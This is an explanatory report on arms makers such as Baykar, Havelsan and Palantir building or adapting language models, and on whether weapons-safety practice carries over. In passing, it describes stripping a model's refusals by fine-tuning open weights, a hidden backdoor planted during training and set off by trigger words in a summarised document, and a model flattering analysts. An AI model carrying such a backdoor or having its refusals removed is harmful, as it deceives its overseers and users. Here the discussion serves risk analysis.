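# Defence Contractors, General-Purpose Language Models and the Transfer of Military Safety Practice

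## Defence firms, language models and three meanings of safety

Several companies that make weapons now also make, adapt or run large language models, AI programs that answer questions and write text or computer code on request. Baykar, a Turkish manufacturer of armed drones, is the clearest example. By November 2026 it had exported its drones to 40 countries, and one type, the Bayraktar TB2, had passed 1,250,000 flight hours, according to *About Us* by the T3 Foundation, a Turkish body that promotes technology among young people. Baykar is the foundation's sole supporter, and Baykar's *Social Responsibilities* lists a public chatbot, T3 AI, among the foundation's projects, alongside scholarships, a technology festival and a digital encyclopedia. Selçuk Bayraktar chairs both the company and the foundation's board of trustees.

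The two products have little in common as engineering. A drone is built to a specification that covers how far it must fly, what it must carry and in what weather. T3 AI is a general-purpose model, meaning a language model built to handle tasks that its maker did not list in advance, and nobody can write down everything the public will ask it. Other weapons makers have also moved into language models. Some are defence primes, companies that contract directly with a defence ministry for whole weapons or systems and answer for their subcontractors. Others are state arms firms, which a government or its armed forces own or control. A few train their own models, while the American companies Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin work mainly with models made by AI companies. All of them come from a trade in which a careless mistake can kill the operator, which raises the question of whether they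 bring the same care to language models. The answer depends on how developers make these models, which part of the work each firm does, and what "safe" means.

### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages, which often overlap and are sometimes handled by different organisations. Developers first gather a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material.

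In the next stage, pre-training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to improve similar predictions. This cycle runs over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably.

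Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples to change its knowledge or behaviour. Developers may supply worked examples from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images. They may also score the model's answers, using people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check, and then adjust the weights to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Much of a model's manner comes from this stage, including its refusals, when it declines a request because of how its developers trained or instructed it.

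Fine-tuning a model costs far less than developing one from scratch. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned one of its models on the outputs of a stronger one for about $10,000, excluding pre-training. A company that could never afford to develop a leading system can therefore easily afford to change how someone else's model behaves.

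Users interact with a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web search and other software. A system may include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on other computers. Deployment means putting the whole system to its intended use. Developers then monitor how it performs and correct it, usually by fine-tuning the model further or connecting it to newer information, because repeating pre-training would cost too much.

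### Why holding the weights matters

A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without permission. This appeals strongly to a ministry that handles secrets, because it can keep the model on its own machines, send no documents to an outside company, and keep working if the supplier withdraws or changes its terms.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter them, whether to adapt the model to a new field or to remove its refusals through fine-tuning. The risk is therefore greatest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Publication is irreversible because copies survive elsewhere even if a website takes the file down, and the developer cannot make the owners of those copies install a correction. A company that keeps its weights private can repair its model for every customer at once, and can monitor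 use or cut a customer off.

There are several degrees of access to a model between full secrecy and free download. Some companies let customers use a model only through a particular application, and others let customers' software send it requests. Some also let customers change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, within limits the company sets, while the weights stay on the company's computers.

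Theft bypasses all these arrangements. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they judged that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Arms makers have long experience of guarding things that enemies want. However, a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so a stock check that would reveal a missing missile would not reveal the theft.

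### Four activities that go by the name of building

When a defence firm announces that it has built a language model, the verb may cover any of four activities.

| Activity | What the firm decides | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The training text, the design, all fine-tuning | Computer chips and published methods |
| Continued training of another's model | New examples, new refusals, a new field or language | The base model and whatever went into it |
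| Integration into a product | Instructions, filters, data sources, tools, who sees the output | The weights |
| Hosting | Where the model runs, who may reach it, what the logs keep | The model, and often the product too |

Training from scratch gives a firm the most control over a model's behaviour, because only the firm that does it can choose what the model never learns. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the training text was ten times as effective against later malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, though such filtering can also make a model lose useful abilities. They also report that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities, so control over the training text does not let a firm reliably foresee the result.

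A firm that further trains another company's model can substantially change how it answers, but it inherits whatever that training leaves unchanged. If the original model has a weakness that attackers can exploit, the adapted version will probably have it too, and the firm may never have seen the data that would explain it.

Integration controls a model's behaviour without changing its weights. An integrator can give the model a role, block some of its answers and limit which records it can access. The integrator also decides what happens as a result of an answer, which may affect the risk of accidents more than anything inside the model. For example, a false sentence that would only waste an editor's time in a draft memo could do much more harm if it were fed automatically into a system that assigns aircraft.

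A firm that hosts a model can shut it off and keep out unauthorised users, but a firm that only hosts has almost no control over the model's answers. One company may do several of these things at once, and the label on the finished product seldom shows which.

### Three meanings of safety

Weapons engineers have a settled definition of safety. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines it as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. (GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) records a first amendment in September 2023.) The standard also defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in *unintentional* death, injury or damage. This limits the definition of safety, which would otherwise make every working warhead unsafe. A missile strike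 is a mishap if a sensor failure sends the missile into the wrong building, but not if the missile works as intended and destroys the building its crew aimed at.

System safety is the discipline of finding, ranking and reducing the ways a system can cause such accidents. Its stated aim is acceptable risk within the limits set by military effectiveness, time and cost, so some accidents may still happen. The discipline also rests on a particular idea of a system, which the Department of Defense defines as something that performs "a designated function within a stated environment with specified results".

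Security is protection against people who mean harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define it for AI as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the system and it remains available. They use message transmission to show that security needs its own tools, because a precaution that works against accidents can fail against an attacker. To detect errors caused by noise on a line, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and the receiver can repeat the calculation and compare the results. An attacker can defeat this by altering the message and calculating a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

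AI researchers added the third meaning, alignment. Bengio and colleagues define it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They say these humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. These groups may want much the same thing from a chatbot for schoolchildren but different things from a model for an army. For example, an officer may see a refusal as a malfunction when the developer considers it good behaviour.

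A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Lin and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is safe under normal conditions but that hackers could take over remotely. Their example separates accident from attack, and alignment is distinct from both. A model on a sealed military network could have excellent security and never crash, yet tend to tell analysts what they already believe. Whether that flattery counts as a safety problem depends on what the speaker means by safety.

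Usage really is that unsettled. Lin and colleagues place alignment inside safety and keep deliberate attack out. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious misuse as a safety matter along with malfunction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to the AI industry's usage from the military side: it argues that revised definitions of "safety" and of "safety case" depart from established military standards, and that speculative claims about AI safety may serve to justify the deployment of risky systems. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.)

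### The transfer claim

Evidence could support or undermine the claim that *firms used to building weapons safely will build language models safely*. The claim rests on three premises.

1. The firms have a safety culture, that is, shared habits and incentives that lead them to put safety first often enough when it conflicts with schedule, cost or mission.
2. The methods in which that culture consists, such as the analysis of hazards and the testing of remedies, fit language models.
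3. The firms do apply those methods to the language models they make or adapt.

The claim is plausible at first sight, because people carry habits from one job to another, and in some firms the same leaders oversee both kinds of work. TRT World's *Baykar chief warns of threat posed by AI-driven tech monopolists* covers a June 2026 speech in which Bayraktar presented T3 AI and Baykar's autonomous drone swarms as products of one movement of young engineers. At the national level, Türkiye wants to repeat in AI what it achieved in arms manufacture, according to Daily Sabah's *In AI, Türkiye wants to replicate gains achieved in defense industry*. That ambition concerns industrial strength, though, and a country could build a strong AI industry without making its AI systems safe.

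The claim uses the word "safely" twice, possibly in different senses. For weapons, it normally means without accidents, while for language models it often means that the model declines dangerous requests and does what people intend. A firm could therefore have an admirable record of avoiding weapons accidents but no experience in getting models to behave this way. The overlap is probably greatest in security, since an arms maker already has guards, vetted staff and closed networks, all of which can help protect a model's weights.

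Whether the methods fit is harder to judge, because they assume a designated function in a stated environment, which a general-purpose model does not readily have. An integrator can restore some of that structure by confining the model to one task, such as summarising maintenance reports, but a public chatbot is not confined in this way. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* contends that proper military procedures would easily have exposed the risks in trials of AI models for defence use. If that is right, it supports the view that the methods fit but weakens the view that people use them, since the paper's complaint is that the trials went ahead without them.

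A firm might leave its own methods unused for practical reasons. MIL-STD-882E applies to an American contractor when a solicitation or contract requires it, so it would ordinarily not cover a chatbot that a firm offers to the public rather than to a defence ministry. The firm may also have built only part of the system. If it integrates somebody else's model, it can examine its own filters and connections strictly, but it cannot inspect training data it has never seen.

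The argument works only if all three premises hold, but if any of them is false, that would not show that the firm's models are dangerous. A defence firm might have a well-behaved model for reasons unrelated to weapons, for instance because it adapted one that the original developer had already trained to behave well.

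## Baykar, Havelsan and state arms firms: training their own models

Two Turkish arms firms have presented their own language models. Baykar and the T3 Foundation develop T3 AI for the general public. Havelsan, a defence software company that belongs to the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation and so counts as a state arms firm, offers its model, MAIN, to institutions that want to keep their documents on their own machines. Both firms call their models national. How far either firm controls what its model learned depends on where the weights came from, and at the launches both were much vaguer about the weights' origin than about the models' purpose.

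### T3 AI

Selçuk Bayraktar first spoke of a Turkish language model in December 2023, at the Take Off start-up summit in Istanbul. According to SavunmaTR's *T3 AI'LE Türkiye'nin Büyük Dil Modeli* (2024), he said the T3 Foundation's community had begun work on it with Baykar's support. The foundation announced the name, T3 AI'LE, on 24 February 2024. It is a pun on the Turkish words *aile* ("family") and *ile* ("with"). A week later, in *Türkiyes Big Language Model with T3 AI'LE* (2024), the foundation called for volunteers and described a project centred on Turkish but meant to cover all languages.

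The foundation is formally separate from Baykar, although the two have been close from the start. KÜRE Ansiklopedi's *T3 Foundation* traces it to 2016 and to the building where Baykar began its drone work. Their work on T3 AI is hard to separate. The foundation recruits the volunteers and runs the competitions, but Cemal Fatih Kuyucu, who leads Baykar's AI unit, explained the model to parliament in April 2025. Anyone with a complaint about the model would first have to find out which organisation is responsible for it.

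By the summer of 2024, the foundation had a version of the model ready to distribute. In *T3 AI Hackathon Applications Are Now Open!* (2024), it invited public bodies, companies and universities to build applications on the model. Competitors were to receive API access and, according to Ibn Haldun University's *T3 AI Hackathon Applications Started* (2024), the weight files. Offering the weights is more consequential than offering API access, because the foundation gives up control over the copies.

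The public trial began on Friday 11 July 2025, on a social network that Baykar and the foundation had just launched. Users tagged the model in a post and it replied in Turkish or other languages. The trial seems to have lasted one day, since Daily Sabah's *Beta version of 1st Turkish large language model T3AI launched* (2025) reports that it started and ended that Friday. A farewell post said T3 AI would return "renewed and a lot stronger". Baykar still lists the chatbot, and Bayraktar was promoting it in June 2026.

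Daily Sabah credits 1,792 volunteers from 67 provinces. Kuyucu had told parliament three months earlier that more than 4,000 had taken part, so the figures may count different things, such as people who signed up and people who contributed. The partners included the education ministry, the state broadcaster TRT and Microsoft. Turkish Minute's *Turkish defense contractor, gov't-backed foundation launch social media platform with integrated AI* adds the Presidency's Digital Transformation Office, and notes that Bayraktar is President Erdoğan's son-in-law. The developers promoted the network as a "safe and national alternative" to foreign platforms, while critics doubted that it would be independent of the government. "Safe" in that slogan seems to mean something closer to security against foreign influence than to the prevention of accidents, and that would not reassure users worried about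 domestic influence.

The trial was also labelled "ethical AI" and "open-source". Nobody can check the first label without a definition or a test. The hackathon gives some support to the second, since outsiders were to get the weights. But the reports of the trial didn't name a licence, which would determine what people may do with the model. They also omitted the base model, its size and any safety test results, and Kuyucu's testimony didn't supply any of these details.

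The third label, "first", appeared in an Anadolu Ajansı report that called T3 AI the first Turkish large language model. Yeni Şafak carried the report as *Turkish large language model T3 AI launches beta version* (2025). The claim is wrong on any ordinary reading. *Performance Comparison of Turkish Language Models* (2024) lists an August 2023 version of Meta's Llama 2 tuned on Turkish instructions and a similar January 2024 version of a model by the French company Mistral. Havelsan launched MAIN 17 months before the T3 AI trial. The claim might be true if "first" meant the first model trained from scratch for Turkish, but its makers would then have to say that they had trained it that way.

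### Making a Turkish model from a foreign one

A company that wants a Turkish model seldom has to train one from scratch. The online retailer Trendyol released a Turkish model in February 2024, and *Performance Comparison of Turkish Language Models* describes how the company built it. Trendyol took the version of Llama 2 with about 7 billion weights and trained it further on 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The result was a base model under Trendyol's own name, which the company then fine-tuned on 180,000 Turkish instructions to produce a chatbot.

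For both steps it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of further training that needs fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning. A model's weights are arranged in large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a grid *W*, which has *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner grids: *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Because *r* is small, LoRA trains only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, a size found in Llama 2, setting *r* to 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1 per cent. All changes must fit this restricted form, so LoRA tends to be better at shifting a model's language or manner than at replacing knowledge from its earlier training.

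The developers of MODA, another Turkish model, started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. They continued its training, fine-tuned it cheaply and then merged models. Merging combines the weights of models that descend from the same base. In its simplest form, a developer subtracts the base model's weights from those of each descendant, scales the differences and adds them all back to the base:

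*merged = base + a(first − base) + b(second − base)*

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each descendant contributes. Merging takes almost no computing power and can combine, for example, a model that writes good Turkish with one that follows instructions well. But no training run produced the merged model's weights, so good test results for the two descendants do not establish how the merged model will behave.

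An adapted model can inherit political tendencies from its base model. A Turkish model built on Qwen, for example, could inherit a Chinese company's caution about Xinjiang, a subject many Turks feel strongly about. The new developer can look for such tendencies and train against them, but can't examine the original training text because Alibaba has not published it.

Türkiye's shortage of computing power gives its arms firms a strong reason to adapt existing models rather than train their own. Metin Sancar, research director at the Turkish carmaker Togg and a veteran of the arms firms Aselsan and TUSAŞ, told parliament's AI commission that Togg had 48 graphics processors, the chips used for training, and that GPT-4 had used 25,000. He also complained that the computers at TÜBİTAK, the state research council, were open to academic but not commercial work. Togg builds driving software rather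 than language models, but an arms firm that wanted to train a large model from scratch in Türkiye would face the same shortage on a bigger scale.

### MAIN and the claim of independence

Havelsan introduced MAIN at its own AI conference on 1 February 2024. Two weeks earlier, TRT World's *Turkish defence firm Havelsan introduces indigenous AI-based assistant* (2024) had described it as running on an "indigenous GPT model", the same general type of model as the one behind ChatGPT. The project was then about a year old and had started with a small team. Berkan Demirel, who led Havelsan's AI group, recalled that management would normally have voted on whether to go ahead, but this time skipped the vote and declared the project too important not to finish. That decision shows commitment, but it also removed a chance for someone to object.

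MAIN's selling point is confidentiality. It is supposed to run inside a closed network, so officials need not paste documents into a public chatbot. TRT World's *Turkish defence firm's AI platform promises security for institutional data* (2024) names military bodies, public institutions and private companies as intended customers. One proposed use was sorting citizens' petitions to the Presidency's communications centre so that each reached the right office and got a prompt answer.

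Havelsan has since offered MAIN in two sizes, with 9 billion and 70 billion parameters. Size matters on a closed network because the customer has to own the hardware. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up about 18 gigabytes and can run on one good graphics card, while the larger takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs several.

Havelsan has also brought MAIN into ADVENT, its combat management system for warships, which combines readings from a ship's sensors into one picture and helps the crew direct its weapons. If MAIN left one aircraft out of a summary that a tired officer relied on, the ship could miss an attack or fire at the wrong target. Running MAIN on a closed network would not prevent that. The first safety question about MAIN aboard a ship is whether it only answers the crew's questions or whether other parts of ADVENT act on its output.

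At the launch Arif Furkan Mendi, Havelsan's business development director, said that the company had compiled open-source data to create its own model and had "no dependency on external software or products". Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because almost everyone who trains language models uses foreign chips and programming tools written largely abroad. Mendi may have meant only that MAIN needs no outside service while it is running, which is entirely possible and valuable for a navy. The same would be true of a foreign model such as Qwen, since Alibaba could neither receive data from a copy on a sealed Turkish server nor switch it off.

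A closed network lets a firm operate a model independently, but it doesn't remove the risks of using a model that someone else trained. Someone who plants a hidden weakness during the original training does not need a connection to the model later. Particular words can trigger the weakness whenever they reach the model, for example in a document that an analyst asks it to summarise.

Mendi's statement suggests that Havelsan did not start from another developer's weights. The two model sizes match those of popular open-weight models from Google (9 billion parameters) and Meta (70 billion), but this proves nothing either way. MODA does not settle the question. It lists a Berkan Demirel at the state satellite operator Türksat as an author, but he may not be the Berkan Demirel who led Havelsan's group. Even if he is, his work on a Chinese base model at Türksat would not show what Havelsan used.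 Havelsan could resolve the question by naming the base model or describing the pre-training run.

### What Baykar told parliament

The fullest public account of Baykar's approach to AI is in TBMM's *Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025), the Turkish parliament's transcript of visits its AI commission made on 28 April 2025. Speaking for Baykar, Kuyucu described a design rule for aircraft that safety engineers would recognise. He said the company uses established science wherever that works and AI only for what remains, rather than handing all its data to an AI system and waiting to see what comes out. If Baykar can already fly an aircraft well by known methods, it sees no reason to train an AI system to fly from scratch.

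This is a sensible way to limit uncertainty, but it does not carry over to T3 AI. Engineers have equations for lift and drag that they can trust within known limits. They have no such equations for what makes an answer about history or medicine good, so a language model has no large, well-understood part to which AI could be a small addition. Nearly all of its behaviour comes from its learned weights. Baykar can surround them with filters and reliable sources, but the weights still generate the answer, and they are the component Baykar understands least.

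Kuyucu's remedy was better data. He said that a language model's answers depend on its sources, and that this was why Baykar's circle had started KÜRE, a digital encyclopedia whose articles have known authors and editors. Traceable sources help because someone can correct the article behind a wrong answer. However, an encyclopedia contains far less text than pre-training needs, and named authors can still be biased. KÜRE is a project of the T3 Foundation, so a model that learned about the foundation from KÜRE would repeat the foundation's account of itself.

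Kuyucu argued almost the reverse about copyright. He wanted to train on the Turkish books in the country's libraries and regretted that the law protecting their authors stood in the way. He said the project needed the books only to learn how Turkish words follow one another, not for the information in them. But a model that learns to predict the next words of a book picks up some of its claims along with its grammar, which is why he wanted a trustworthy encyclopedia.

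The first risk he listed was damage to culture. He feared that foreign models would give Turkish users the answers their makers preferred, and that other states could use them to steer people's decisions. He also listed unequal treatment, lost jobs and privacy. He thought one of the worst outcomes would be the public deciding that AI is bad, which would leave Türkiye behind. He did not discuss how T3 AI should respond to a dangerous request or how often it invents facts. This was a short talk to legislators about national policy, so the omission is weak evidence about what Baykar tests in private. However, the talk cannot support the idea that Baykar brings its aviation methods to T3 AI.

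He did make two proposals that bear on safety. The first was to involve a person in any decision that AI makes, so that somebody is identifiably responsible. This suits a drone with an operator better than a chatbot, whose user is usually the only person who can check an answer before it has consequences. The second was a set of national benchmarks, or standard tests, which suitable Turkish institutions would develop and use to label models. A model might be tested on tax law, the school curriculum or cultural values. The tax test would be fairly easy to mark, but the values test would depend heavily on who wrote it, and a government could use it to penalise unwelcome answers.

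One exchange showed that rules on AI and data apply more to the T3 AI chatbot than to Baykar's armed drones. Osman Gazi Güçlütürk of Galatasaray University pointed out that the EU's AI rules do not apply to defence and that Turkish data-protection law exempts much of it, and asked where Baykar felt constrained. Kuyucu replied that the obstacles he had in mind came from the foundations' civilian projects, and gave T3 AI and copyright as his example.

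Baykar's work on language models and its work on aircraft may not stay separate. Kuyucu named "natural-language-based" autonomy as one of four areas of the company's work on aircraft, and he looked forward to machines that people could talk to instead of using screens and controls. He did not say that these machines would use T3 AI. If Baykar builds such an aircraft, it will have to show that the system is fit to receive orders even though it may misread a sentence.

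### Bayraktar's argument for open, auditable models

At the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Summit in Istanbul on 13 June 2026, Bayraktar called the dominance of global technology companies a greater threat to independence than conventional armies on the border, according to Anadolu Ajansı, the state news agency. He argued that nearly all civilian technology had been turned into a weapon, and proposed an alliance in which Türkiye would share its technology with friendly and oppressed peoples. TRT World summarises his demand as "independent, transparent, and auditable open-source ecosystems" for developing countries and allied nations.

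There is a good safety argument for holding a model's weights. A ministry that rents access to a foreign model has to take the supplier's word for what is in it, and the supplier may change it overnight. With the weights, the ministry can freeze one version and test it for as long as it likes, and outside researchers can repeat the tests, which is close to what weapons buyers expect.

However, an audit based on weights alone would be limited, because nobody can tell a model's purposes or sources by reading billions of numbers. An auditor would also want to know the base model, the contents of the training text, the fine-tuning examples and the results of earlier tests, including the bad ones. The publicity for T3 AI's trial included little of this information. Openness also helps people who want to remove a model's refusals, a drawback that Bayraktar has to weigh against the benefits of inspection.

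He also offered an answer to the shortage of computing power. He said the giants were building pyramids by brute force, while better methods had recently let language models do more with much less computing. He pointed to the human brain, which found the laws of physics on less than 20 watts. The brain proves that intelligence can run on little power, but engineers can't learn from that fact alone how to build it. Methods have improved, and LoRA is an example, but it needs little computing because it adapts a model that someone else has already pre-trained. A country can use LoRA to get a good national model quickly, but will then depend on whoever made the base model.

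### State institutes and arms firms elsewhere

At the same summit the Turkish government planned to unveil Bilge, an assistant developed by TÜBİTAK. Yüzde 100 Yerli's *Türkiye's Domestic AI Assistant "Bilge" to be Unveiled on June 13* (2026) describes Bilge's language model as "100 percent domestic". TÜBİTAK is a research body rather than an arms firm, although its institutes do defence work, so Türkiye does not rely on arms firms alone for a national model. TÜBİTAK's involvement may also leave the state, Havelsan and Baykar's circle competing for the same scarce chips and specialists.

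The United Arab Emirates divides the work in a similar way. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained the Falcon models from scratch. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei et al., 2023) reports that the largest has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 processors. It also describes the training text, most of which came from the web. The institute released part of that text with the weights. Outsiders can use this information to check that the institute trained the models itself, and it is far more than Baykar or Havelsan disclosed at their launches. EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state arms group, is a separate organisation, though Faisal Al Bannai has held top posts both there and at the council that oversees the institute. The Falcon models therefore show what a state close to its arms industry can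 train, but they are not evidence of an arms firm's safety practice.

China's NORINCO, a state arms firm that makes armoured vehicles and artillery, used a civilian company's model instead of training its own. Reuters reported in October 2025 that NORINCO had unveiled a military vehicle, the P60, which used DeepSeek's AI and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an arms firm can build on its models without asking permission. In such a case, NORINCO integrates the model into the vehicle. It can test the vehicle as thoroughly as any other, but it did not choose what the model learned.

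Of these organisations, a research institute that does not sell weapons documented its training best. Baykar and Havelsan say they develop their own models, and the table separates what they and the others have claimed from what they have shown. It omits NORINCO, which in the reported case used a model that another company had trained.

| Model and developer | Starting point | Intended users | Who holds the weights | Public safety evidence |
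|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 AI (T3 Foundation and Baykar) | Not named in Kuyucu's testimony or at the 2025 trial | General public | The developers; the 2024 hackathon also offered them to competitors | A very short public trial, reported without test results |
| MAIN (Havelsan) | Its own model, according to Havelsan | Armed forces, public bodies, companies | Havelsan, and perhaps customers with closed networks | A promise of closed operation, which concerns security; no test results in the launch report |
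| Bilge (TÜBİTAK) | "100 percent domestic", according to Yüzde 100 Yerli | General assistant | Not established | Not established |
| Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | Trained from scratch | Researchers and companies | Anyone who accepts the licence | Published evaluations, and a warning to add safeguards before putting it to use |

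## Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin: adapting other companies' models

Baykar and Havelsan present their language models as their own work, while the best-known American defence firms openly build on models from technology companies. Palantir sells software that armies and businesses use to combine their data and act on it. Anduril makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, makes fighter jets and missiles. By late 2026 none of the three, and apparently no other large American prime contractor, had announced a base model of its own.

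### Why they leave pre-training to others

Lockheed Martin's sales exceed $70 billion a year, so it could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs. But it would have to spend that much again on every new generation and compete with AI companies for the few people who have run training on that scale. Even companies founded to make military AI "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI", says Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who invests in such companies, in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. They take open-weight models and make them usable on secret networks.

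The Pentagon, the main buyer, also wants a choice of models. Anthropic had been the only large commercial AI maker with models approved for use there, and according to Fortune (2026) they came in through a partnership with Palantir. After a dispute over limits on their use, the department began replacing them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the move at about 90 per cent complete in September 2026. Palantir's share of the work, including the military's Maven Smart System, had moved months before. Michael thought relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

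The British government is paying for the same flexibility. *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced the first contracts of a scheme to support British AI companies. One, worth £3.1 million, went to the defence technology firm Arondite for software that lets the armed forces replace one supplier's model with another's without rebuilding the system around it. A prime contractor with its own base model would give such customers another option, but it would also have a motive to use that model in its own systems even when a rival's was better.

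### One request inside Palantir's software

Palantir's products put a layer of ordinary software between the language model and the customer's data and operations. Foundry collects the data. The Ontology represents it as objects, such as aircraft, parts and mechanics, along with the connections between them and the actions people may take on them. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects language models to Foundry and the Ontology.

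A logistics officer at an air base might ask which transport aircraft can fly on Thursday and want to order parts for the others. The request would typically pass through six steps.

1. The software identifies the officer and looks up what she may see and do.
2. It sends the model her request, together with a list of the searches and actions that the model may ask for. The model has no direct connection to the database.
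3. The model asks for the maintenance records of the base's transport aircraft. The software runs the search with the officer's own permissions, so a record that she may not open never reaches the model.
4. The model reads the records that come back, drafts an answer and proposes an order for two hydraulic pumps.
5. The software checks that the officer may place such an order. It can also hold the order until she or a superior approves it.
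6. The software logs the request, the records, the model's output and the approval.

This is good engineering, and it is familiar from work with dangerous machinery. The designers assume that the model may fail, and they limit the damage with parts they understand better. The arrangement also makes the model replaceable, because a new one only has to accept the same requests and return answers in the same form.

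The checks govern access and authority, but do little to ensure that the model's output is accurate. Suppose a mechanic has written that an aircraft is fit for ground runs only, meaning the crew may start its engines but not take off. If the model omits this restriction and lists the aircraft as ready, it breaks no access rule. An order for the wrong pump will also go through if it is within the officer's spending limit. The log will help an investigator afterwards, but somebody still has to notice the mistake at the time.

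### Owning the weights

In June 2026 Palantir and the chip designer Nvidia offered American government agencies customised versions of Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. An agency can run its version on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to unsecured networks, and fine-tune it there on its own records. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, the agency keeps full ownership of the resulting model, including its weights. Nvidia supplies the base model and the chips, while Palantir supplies the software that controls access to data and keeps the audit trail.

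Nvidia argues that openness makes the models safer, because independent researchers can find weaknesses and biases that one organisation would miss. This argument is fair for the base model but much weaker for a version that an agency fine-tunes on secret records behind an air gap, because the researchers who examined the base model will never see that version. Fine-tuning may have changed the behaviour they checked. The agency therefore needs its own testers, with clearance to see the data and time to repeat the work.

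The companies also want the models to keep learning while in use. NVIDIA describes a cycle in which agencies feed new data and users' reactions back into training. If the logistics officer corrects the false report that an aircraft is ready, her correction can become a training example. But if she and her colleagues are busy and routinely accept such reports, their acceptance can become one too, and the model will learn to make the mistake more often.

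Results from Palantir's customers suggest how fast the cycle can run. In 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Ryan Taylor, Palantir's revenue chief, told investors that L3Harris, an American maker of military radios and sensors, had fine-tuned open models on its own data. In less than 48 hours, one of them outperformed the leading commercial model L3Harris had been using, and in preliminary results it cut costs by 95 per cent. Nvidia, another Palantir customer, reported that its smallest model could beat its largest after such training, and that it could retrain the small one in a couple of hours on a single processor.

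Taylor was making a sales pitch, and he did not describe the tasks or the tests. The results are still believable, because a small model trained for one job often beats a large general-purpose one. For safety, the speed of retraining may matter more than the 95 per cent figure. Each retrained model needs new tests, and an agency that can retrain one in a couple of hours will be tempted to do so more often than it can test.

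Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues for open models mainly on grounds of control. In November 2026 he described Palantir's products as containing "ontologized, fine-tuned open-weight models" that improve as customers use them, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026). Taylor had made the argument more aggressively on the August results call, which 鲍 covers in *Palantir电话会*. He said that companies without Palantir were wasting money on worthless output while handing their most important secrets to AI companies, which would train future models on them. That exaggerates the danger, because the big AI companies commonly promise in their business contracts not to train on customers' data, though customers have to trust them to keep that promise.

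Palantir has a commercial interest here as well. Taylor reminded investors of the company's "commoditized cognition thesis", the idea that models will become cheap and interchangeable. If they do, customers will have more to spend on the software around them, which is what Palantir sells. One objection in July 2026 was that Palantir praised open models without having published any. This weakens Karp's credibility as a champion of openness, but it doesn't hurt an agency as long as Nvidia's weights are good.

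Another objection is to Palantir's use of the word "sovereign" for these products. In *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack*, Stanciuc (2026) examined a version for companies' supply chains and found that the customer controls its own data but depends on two American companies for the Ontology, the models, the optimisation software and the chips. The June offer to agencies partly addresses this, because an agency that owns its tuned weights can take them elsewhere. But it would have to leave behind the permissions, searches and logs that made the model useful to the logistics officer, and rebuilding those might take much longer than retraining the model.

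### Anduril: language on top of narrow systems

Anduril's central product is Lattice, a software platform that combines data from radar, cameras, drones and watchtowers into one picture. Sacra's *Anduril's Lattice Anchored Ecosystem* explains that the platform then automatically detects and tracks objects and assigns equipment to deal with them. Much of this needs no language model. A perception system turns a camera image into a label, such as "drone" or "bird", with a position, and a control system turns a position into a movement. Engineers can list the possible outputs of such systems and measure how often each is wrong, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

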